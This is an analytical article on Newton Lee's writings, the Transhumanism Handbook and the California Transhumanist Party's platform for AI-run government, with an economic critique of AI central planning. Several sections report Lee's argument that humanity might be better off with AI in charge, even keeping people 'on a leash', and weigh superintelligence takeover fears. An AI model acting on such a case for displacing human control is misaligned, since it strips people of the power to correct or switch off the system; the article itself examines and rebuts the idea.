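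Lee sees Google as a gatekeeper that makes knowledge available to almost anyone but also influences what they find. The book's clearest example comes from a contributor, the psychologist Robert Epstein, who argues that a search engine could change the result of an election by favouring one candidate in its rankings. He discusses India's 2014 election, where he and a colleague had tested the effect on undecided voters. They used a search engine they had built themselves, so the experiment is evidence that biased rankings can change opinions, but not that Google biased its rankings. Five other chapters are practical guides for businesses on how to rank well on Google and advertise there.

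### What Google It says about AI and transhumanism

In the third chapter of *Google It*, Lee (2016) proposes "King Solomon's challenge" as a successor to the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. In the Bible, two women claim the same baby, and Solomon orders his men to cut the child in half. One woman gives up her claim to save the baby, and Solomon awards it to her. Lee points out that a DNA test might fail if the women were identical twins, and that Solomon found the more caring parent, who may not have been the biological mother. Lee wants machines to have this kind of wisdom.

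The story illustrates the difference between knowing facts and judging well, but it is not yet a test. Lee describes one admirable decision, without the procedure and the way to fail that Turing included. The decision also depended on a bluff. Once people knew that the judge was bluffing, both women would give up the baby, and the method of a machine that thousands of courts relied on would not stay secret for long.

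Lee then asks whether people will let machines make decisions for them. His example is a self-driving car facing the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's question of whether the driver of a runaway tram should steer away from five people if doing so kills one. Lee argues that citizens already give up some control to police and courts and do not take up arms over a few bad officers or unfair trials. Machines will also make mistakes, he says, but fewer and less deadly ones than people. This is a sound argument for a car that has proved safer than human drivers. But citizens can appeal a verdict or vote out a sheriff, and Lee does not say what the equivalent would be for a machine.

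He also writes that in February 2016 US regulators granted a nonhuman the status of "driver" under federal law. In fact, the regulators only told Google how they would interpret the word in certain vehicle safety standards. They did not license its software to drive.

Lee thinks superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, is inevitable. He quotes Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, who reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence would soon surpass it because circuits are faster than nerves and machines can share knowledge instantly. Lee also quotes Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings that such a machine could end humanity or take control of it. He replies that people improve by playing against stronger opponents and seeking help from those who know more. He argues that a superintelligent machine would be like good doctors,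 who "cure their patients without killing them".

A good doctor is safe because she wants her patients to live. The comparison holds only if a machine would want this too, which Hawking and Musk doubted. Lee accepts that a "nasty divorce" between humans and machines would be fatal, and he takes some comfort from the founding of OpenAI, but he does not explain how to make the machine a good doctor. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom selectively, citing his view that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy, although most of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how people could lose control of it.

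Lee begins his case for transhumanism in the same chapter by arguing that everyone is a transhumanist to some degree, because pacemakers, artificial limbs and antibiotics already use technology to prolong or improve life. This broad definition makes the movement seem less strange, but it covers almost everyone and doesn't support the more ambitious aim of defeating death. Lee himself quotes the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, who said he was not really a transhumanist and just wanted to stop people from getting sick.

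People other than Lee wrote most of the later chapters on these subjects. Lee included three by David J. Kelley, a software developer, about a design for a machine with general intelligence and emotions. Emily Peed of IFERS wrote about the movement's divisions and controversies.

### Series and reference works

Lee is also an editor of SpringerBriefs in Computer Science and of the International Series on Computer Entertainment and Media Technology. A series editor normally looks for authors, judges whether a proposal fits the series, consults specialists and advises the publisher whether to accept it. SpringerBriefs are short books, usually 50 to 125 pages, and Lee shares that series with about a dozen other editors. The entertainment series is closer to his own field and to the magazine he edited for ACM. A book in either series is at most evidence of his judgement, because its author did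 the research, made the arguments and wrote the text.

Lee had more responsibility as editor-in-chief of the *Encyclopedia of Computer Graphics and Games*, a role that involves deciding what to cover, finding specialists to write the entries and keeping them consistent. He held the title by 2015, and the finished book came out in 2023. He also shares credit for more specialized books, including *Emotion in Video Game Soundtracking* (2018) with Duncan Williams and *Digital Twin* (2024), about computer models that track real objects, with Soheil Sabri and Kostas Alexandridis.

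### The Transhumanism Handbook

In *The Transhumanism Handbook* (2019), Lee brought together 66 chapters in eight parts:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Brave new world of transhumanism | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence, machine learning and superintelligence | 10 |
| Super longevity and rejuvenation | 12 |
| Biohacking and mental health | 5 |
| Blockchain and cryptocurrency | 3 |
| Art, literature and films | 5 |
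| Society and ethics | 16 |
| Philosophy and religion | 10 |

Springer advertises the book as presenting the views of "more than 70 transhumanists". The table of contents names 67 authors, some of them cautious about the movement. Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian, asks in his chapter's title how far a Christian should go along with it. Lee wrote four chapters, one at the start of each of the first four parts. The final chapter, by Inessa Lee, is about Equalism, an economic theory that Newton Lee's party has adopted.

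Lee's opening chapter in *The Transhumanism Handbook*, "Brave New World of Transhumanism", introduces the book's general case. He argues that humanity has had growing pains for 5,000 years of recorded history, shows no sign of outgrowing them, and must therefore transcend itself. He considers transhumanism the right means because it is open to people of every race, religion, political view and income, and because the species needs it for long-term survival.

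The argument is weakest where it moves from growing pains to transhumanism. Wars and poverty may show that people need better institutions, which would not require new bodies or minds. Lee's chapter on AI, "Beauty Is in the A.I. of the Beholder", suggests an answer. It opens with a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought the world needed an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology and saw little hope of improving behaviour. But if people remain selfish and short-sighted, they will use the better technology that way too. The argument works only if the technology improves its users or is safe in their hands.

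The same chapter's bibliography includes a 1985 paper by John Roach and others on an expert system for pharmacology and drug interactions. According to his author notices, Lee designed such a system at Virginia Tech. The paper is good evidence that such a system existed, but not of Lee's role in designing it.

Contributors wrote the other nine chapters on AI, several of which concern the moral status of machines. Kelley argues that a machine's moral value depends on its capacity for thought and feeling, whatever it is made of, and applies this to regulation. Kyrtin Atreides wrote two chapters on "mediated" superintelligence, in which a group of people forms part of the system's thinking. Rob Lubow discusses conversational AI with empathy, and Eleanor "Nell" Watson discusses how to humanize machines. Nicole Shadowen examines bias in machine learning, and Mariana Todorova covers the philosophy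 and ethics of AI. Scott Hawley imagines AI in public service, and Julia Mossbridge writes about "hacking the human problem".

In the chapter *Transfigurism*, Lincoln Cannon (2019), a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, argues that religion will evolve along with people rather than die out. He defines religion by its function, as shared feeling strong enough to move a community to demanding action. He describes God as at least a projection of what humans might become, and faith as practical trust when knowledge is incomplete. By this definition a political movement could be a religion, so the prediction that religion will survive is almost bound to come true. Cannon's figures suggest that religious transhumanism itself was small, with just over 700 members in his association and just over 400 in its Christian counterpart by 2017.

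Springer promises that the book gives "the whole picture" of transhumanism from secular and religious points of view. The book is broad, but prominent secular critics such as Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas have no chapter, and its editor chaired a transhumanist party, so it is best read as the movement's account of itself. Gennady Stolyarov II, the chairman of the US Transhumanist Party, called the book a milestone, but his praise carries little weight because he is a contributor and was announcing his own chapter, which fills 60 of the 863 pages.

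Two more independent reviews appeared in 2022 in *NOEMA*, a Romanian journal about the philosophy of science. Trăuşan-Matu (2022), *Newton Lee (Ed.): The Transhumanism Handbook*, is three pages long. In the two-page *Newton Lee (ed.): The Transhumanism Handbook*, Bazac (2022) accepts that science now lets people hope for longer, healthier and more capable lives. For Bazac, the fundamental question is what this will cost, and what limits people should therefore accept.

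One possible reply appears in the *Handbook*, where Stolyarov (2019) argues in *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance* that most social problems come from a scarcity of resources and time, which new technology could greatly reduce. If he is right, the price of enhancement should fall along with other prices. But Bazac's question also covers the years before abundance arrives, when a treatment may be expensive or its risks unknown. Cheaper production also would not settle which changes to the human body people should refuse at any price.

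## Transhumanist organizations and the proposal for government by AI, 2014–2026

Lee advised the Transhumanist Party's first presidential candidate and then the party itself. Since 2017 he has chaired a Californian party that wants AI to plan the economy and supercomputers to replace governments.

### Adviser to Istvan and the US party

Zoltan Istvan, a novelist and futurist, started the Transhumanist Party. On its original website, he dates its founding to October 7, 2014, and his nomination for president to that December. He toured the country in a bus painted to look like a coffin. IEEE Spectrum's *AI for President* (2016) attributes his unusual amount of press coverage to this style and to his platform, which included gene editing, longer lives and "morphological freedom", the right to do anything to one's own body that harms nobody else. The interviewer in Scientific American's *Turned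 Off by Trump and Clinton* found him amiable and well aware that he could not win. His real aim was to get people excited about science. He was not on the ballot in any state and received 95 write-in votes, according to Wikipedia's *Transhumanist Party*.

Lee's role as a campaign adviser is self-reported. It appears in his biographical notes on IAmTranshuman and the Lifeboat Foundation's site, while Istvan thanks his advisers without naming them. There is little reason to doubt it, since the party later gave Lee a title, but his advice to Istvan is unknown.

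Lee held the title of education and media adviser to the US Transhumanist Party. The Lifeboat profile dates the role to 2014 and a Coursalytics profile to 2015. The earlier date is possible but leaves little time, because the party had no officers until December 3, 2014. The earliest firm date is May 2017, when the title appeared under a newspaper article by Lee. Gennady Stolyarov II, who became chairman after the 2016 election, also used it for Lee in 2018 and 2019. No announcement marks the end of the role. The Lifeboat profile still lists it in the present tense, but the California party's biography of Lee, which includes a course he finished in 2021, omits it. He may have given up the role before the biography was written, or the biography may be too short to mention it.

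### The California party in practice

The California Transhumanist Party held its first leadership meeting in Burbank on January 27, 2018. A photograph on its website shows seven people in the room, including Lee, and two from the US party on a screen. According to Stolyarov, Lee presented three core ideals, modified from the national party's, and a forthcoming book of essays, evidently the *Transhumanism Handbook*. The two chairmen also discussed future candidates.

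The website lists fourteen leaders. Inessa Lee is vice chairwoman and director of ideology. Four directors cover branches of biology and medicine. They include Greg Fahy, who has worked on preserving organs at very low temperatures, and Anca Selariu, a navy microbiologist who spent 378 days in NASA's replica of a Mars base. Alex Lightman, the director of campaign management, has worked on Democratic campaigns. Nobody has a portfolio for AI, even though the party wants AI to govern. Newton Lee himself, however, trained in the subject.

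The party has no official standing in California elections. To begin qualifying for the state's primaries, an organization only has to notify the Secretary of State, who lists it as a political body attempting to qualify. It must then persuade 0.33% of registered voters, about 75,000 people, to register with it, or collect a much larger number of signatures. Istvan took the first step, and the California Secretary of State's *Political Bodies Attempting to Qualify* includes his party for the June 2016 primary. The lists from 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026 include no transhumanist party. There is also none among the six parties in the California Secretary of State's *Qualified Political Parties for the June 2, 2026, Statewide Direct Primary Election*, or among those that qualified for November 2024. The Nevada Transhumanist Party did register with Nevada's Secretary of State, in August 2015.

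Joining the US party is free, and members who live in California automatically belong to Lee's California party too. In July 2018 the US party had 1,000 members, of whom 704 could vote in the United States. If the share of Californians among those voters matched their share of the US population, about 85 lived in the state, though transhumanists may well be more common there. The California party's Instagram account has more than 246,000 followers, but they can live anywhere and may not support the party's platform.

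The party calls itself the California affiliate of the US party, and Stolyarov treated it as one. However, Wikipedia's list of affiliates, which cites the US party's own list, includes thirteen states and the District of Columbia but not California. The list may be incomplete, or the two parties may have become less closely connected.

The national party has done no better in elections. Charlie Kam, the California party's director of networking, was its presidential candidate in 2020, and Tom Ross followed in 2024. Neither had ballot access in any state. In the summer of 2024, Ross was still looking for electors in Louisiana and Tennessee and for 275 signatures in Tennessee, according to TechBullion's *California Transhumanist Party Offers AI Governance amidst 2024 Presidential Race*. Istvan himself was running as a Democrat for governor of California in the 2026 race when Liron Shapira interviewed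 him. Lee's party is best understood as an advocacy group.

### Lee's case for transhumanism

In *Brave New World of Transhumanism*, Lee bases his argument on the party's three core ideals. The work is a set of slides for a talk to People Unlimited, an Arizona group that promotes radical life extension.

The first ideal is a longer and better life. Lee asks what people would do with another thousand years, and he does not assume they would use them well. He cites the biblical king Hezekiah, who begged God for mercy when he was dying and received fifteen more years. Hezekiah then became arrogant and fathered a son who grew up to be an evil king. The slides do not mention the political risk that life extension would also be available to dictators.

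The second ideal is a society guided by reason and science, with "peace, prosperity, and universal rights for all", almost the same words as the stated goal of IFERS. Lee's future society includes ordinary people, the Amish, genetically enhanced humans, cyborgs, humanoid machines with general intelligence, and human minds uploaded to computers. He celebrates this variety with a line from *Star Trek*, but does not explain what equal rights would mean for such different beings. For example, an uploaded mind that could make a million copies of itself could outvote a city if each copy had a vote.

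The slides present AI mainly as an aid to medicine. Under the heading "Human-machine symbiosis", Lee cites Foldit, a video game about folding proteins. In 2011 its players solved, in less than ten days, a puzzle about an AIDS-causing virus that had stumped scientists for fifteen years. The players supplied the intuition and the software scored their attempts. Foldit is a good example of people and computers achieving more together than either had alone, which is different from putting the computer in charge.

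The third ideal is to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Lee's example is an asteroid that had a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in 2135, with the energy of 80,000 Hiroshima bombs. An impact of that size could devastate a region but would probably not cause human extinction. AI is not among the dangers in the slides. In his short essay for IAmTranshuman, Lee calls transhumanism "the existential solution to the long-term survival of the human race" without naming any danger.

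Istvan's 2016 platform had been more specific, listing AI first among existential risks, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. The Transhumanist Bill of Rights that he took to the US Capitol in December 2015 called for every reasonable precaution against "rogue artificial intelligence".

### Whether humans should stay in charge

Lee discusses the loss of control over AI in *AlphaGo's China showdown*, a May 2017 article in the South China Morning Post. He wrote it just before AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played the world's top-ranked player. Much of the article repeats the AI chapter in *Google It*, including the test of wisdom based on King Solomon and the comparison of an intelligent machine to a good doctor. It adds a reply to Elon Musk, who had warned that people would probably not remain in charge once machines were more intelligent than they were.

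Lee does not dispute the prediction, but replies that "perhaps humanity would be better off if humans were not in charge", because people are responsible for nuclear weapons, global warming, gang wars and pollution. He adds that the universe never elected humans to lead. AI would at best supply excellent teachers, doctors, judges and peacekeepers, and at worst put people "on a leash" to stop them from hurting one another and destroying the planet.

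Lee is right that people have created most of the dangers he lists. This is evidence that humans govern badly, but a machine could still govern worse. His worst case, a machine that keeps people on a leash for their own protection, is far too mild because such a machine would still care about people. Stephen Hawking, whom Lee quotes, feared one that would end the human race. Even the leash would be hard to reconcile with universal rights, because the people on it would have lost the right to object.

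### The eight-point platform

The California party has turned the idea of machines in charge into a programme. Its platform has eight points:

1. AI manages a centrally planned economy and distributes goods and resources evenly.
2. Machines do all the work, so nobody can exploit workers.
3. Digital democracy expands and improves democratic practice.
4. Supercomputers replace governments.
5. The state owns land, businesses and the means of production, and nobody inherits property, including intellectual property.
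6. Advanced technology makes money unnecessary.
7. Healthcare and education are free for everyone.
8. Everyone can afford housing.

Some of these points conflict. The platform calls for state ownership, but its fourth point would abolish governments, so the computers would presumably control the property as well as the plan. It also calls for "affordable" housing, which means little if there is no money. The party could answer that affordable housing is a near-term measure and ending money is a distant goal, but the platform has no timetable.

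The programme is also much more radical than Istvan's. He too expected robots to take most jobs, but he wanted a flat tax for the time being, a basic income that did not enlarge the government, and only "partial" direct digital democracy. He mentioned an economy based on resources rather than money as something to consider over the "extreme long term". Members of the US party voted to adopt its 82 policies in 2017. The California party credits its platform to a theory by two of its leaders, so the eight points do not represent the policy of American transhumanists in general.

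Sources disagree about who created the theory, Equalism. The party's heading credits Inessa and Newton Lee. But Inessa Lee alone wrote the chapter on Equalism in the *Handbook* that Newton Lee edited, and Wikipedia's *Equalism (socio-economic theory)* traces the theory to her work. She probably created it. Newton Lee has publicly endorsed it and may have helped turn it into a platform.

According to Equalism, the uneven distribution of resources divides society into classes and is the main cause of suffering, riots and wars. In this theory, technology will make an even distribution possible after the technological singularity, a predicted point after which machine intelligence improves so fast that the future can no longer be foreseen. The theory's central promise is hard to defend because nobody can know that machines will share resources evenly in a period that can't be foreseen.

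In mid-2020, the party announced an online vote on a universal basic income, a capital tax and free medical care. In TechBullion's *E-Referendum on AI-Powered Economy*, Newton Lee presents equality and the eradication of disease as the answers to the pandemic and racial tension. David J. Kelley's mASI, a "mediated" system of the kind described in the *Handbook*, was to collect and process the votes. The announcement called it the first AI governance system, but collecting votes is much less than governing. Anyone could take part, so the result could not show what Americans wanted. Its developers also believed that mASI could increase company profits, which fits poorly with the party's aim of state ownership of every company.

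In the same announcement, Inessa and Newton Lee said that people would have to overcome their greed before technology could create equality. This weakens their case considerably. Hassabis, whom Lee quotes in the *Handbook*, put his hope in technology rather than behaviour. If equality depends on better behaviour, a supercomputer will not create it. And if people became less greedy, ordinary governments could redistribute much more than they do now.

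### Could AI plan an economy?

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known objection to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that millions of people each hold some of the knowledge an economy needs, much of it about particular times and places, and that prices let them act on it without anyone gathering it in one place.

Suppose roofers use 40 tonnes of copper a month, a phone factory 40 and a hospital builder 20. A mine closes, leaving only 70 tonnes a month. In a market, the price rises. The roofers find that steel will do for most jobs and cut their use to 15 tonnes. The factory redesigns a part and manages with 35. The hospital builder has no substitute and pays more for the same 20. Total use falls to 70 tonnes, and none of them needs to know why copper is scarce. A planner would have to find out how much copper each of them could do without.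 All three would have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and the roofers might not have looked into steel if copper had stayed cheap.

Supporters of planning reply that computers have changed the problem. *Max*, a thought experiment about whether AI could run an economy better than markets, argues that twentieth-century planning failed mainly because planners could not gather and process enough data, and that progress in AI has reopened the question. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, notes that computerized planning and AI share many methods, such as optimization, game theory and machine learning. He uses this parallel to examine the methods and institutions of a planned economy.

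A tiny economy shows what a computer can contribute. Each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel. Households want 80 units of steel goods and 50 of electricity. If *s* is the total output of steel and *e* the total output of electricity, the plan has to satisfy two equations:

*s* = 80 + 0.2*e*

*e* = 50 + 0.5*s*

The solution is 100 units of each. Twenty units of steel go to the power stations, 50 units of electricity go to the steelworks, and households get exactly what they wanted. A real economy has millions of products, and its equations change daily, but computers are very good at this kind of problem. Rapid progress in AI has made it harder to argue that planning would fail for lack of computing power.

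Hayek's objection concerns the numbers that go into the equations. Somebody has to discover that steel needs half a unit of electricity, notice when a better furnace reduces this to 0.4, and find out that households want 80 units rather than 70. AI could learn a lot of this from sensors and sales records. But a sales record is informative because the buyer gave up money that could have bought something else. The party wants to eliminate money, which would also remove the best evidence of what people want most. It could instead give everyone an equal number of points to spend, which would preserve that information. But the points would then be a form of money, and people who saved them would soon have more than people who did not.

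Large companies already plan a great deal internally, as Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski stress in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). This is good evidence that planning can work on a large scale. But Walmart can compare its costs with prices outside the company, and it loses customers to competitors when it plans badly. The California party's planner would have neither outside prices nor competitors. The strongest case for AI planning therefore supports using it in an economy that still has some prices, and the platform rules out such an economy.

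### Who would set the goals

Even a perfect planner would need a goal. In the small economy above, the computer calculated how to make 80 units of steel goods and 50 of electricity, but it could not determine whether households should have those amounts or whether some of the steel should go to a hospital. The platform calls for an "even" distribution, whereas Inessa Lee said in the 2020 announcement that people would receive goods "according to their needs". Equal shares of insulin would be useless to most people and fatal to many diabetics, while distribution by need requires somebody to decide what counts as a need.

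Inessa Lee treated such questions as technical after the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. She called an AI government "the sanest alternative" to both men and said that AI knew how to stop inflation while they did not. Central banks already know how to lower inflation by raising interest rates, but this usually puts some people out of work. The hard part is deciding how much unemployment to accept and who should bear it. An AI could forecast the effects of each choice better than a politician, but it could not find the right choice in the data, because people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what is fair.

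An AI government could also be hard to correct. Citizens can vote out a government, sue it or move their savings abroad. Under the platform, one system would run the government and the economy, and its critics would depend on it for food and housing. The people who maintained it could become very powerful too, since a small change to its goals would affect everyone. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the opposite position on November 30, 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

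Digital democracy is the only part of the platform that could answer this problem, but the party does not explain whether voters could change the system's goals, reverse its decisions or switch it off. Without these powers, their votes would be only advisory. To use them, voters would need people to draft proposals, count the votes independently and make sure the supercomputer carried out the results, and those people would be a government in control of the supercomputer.
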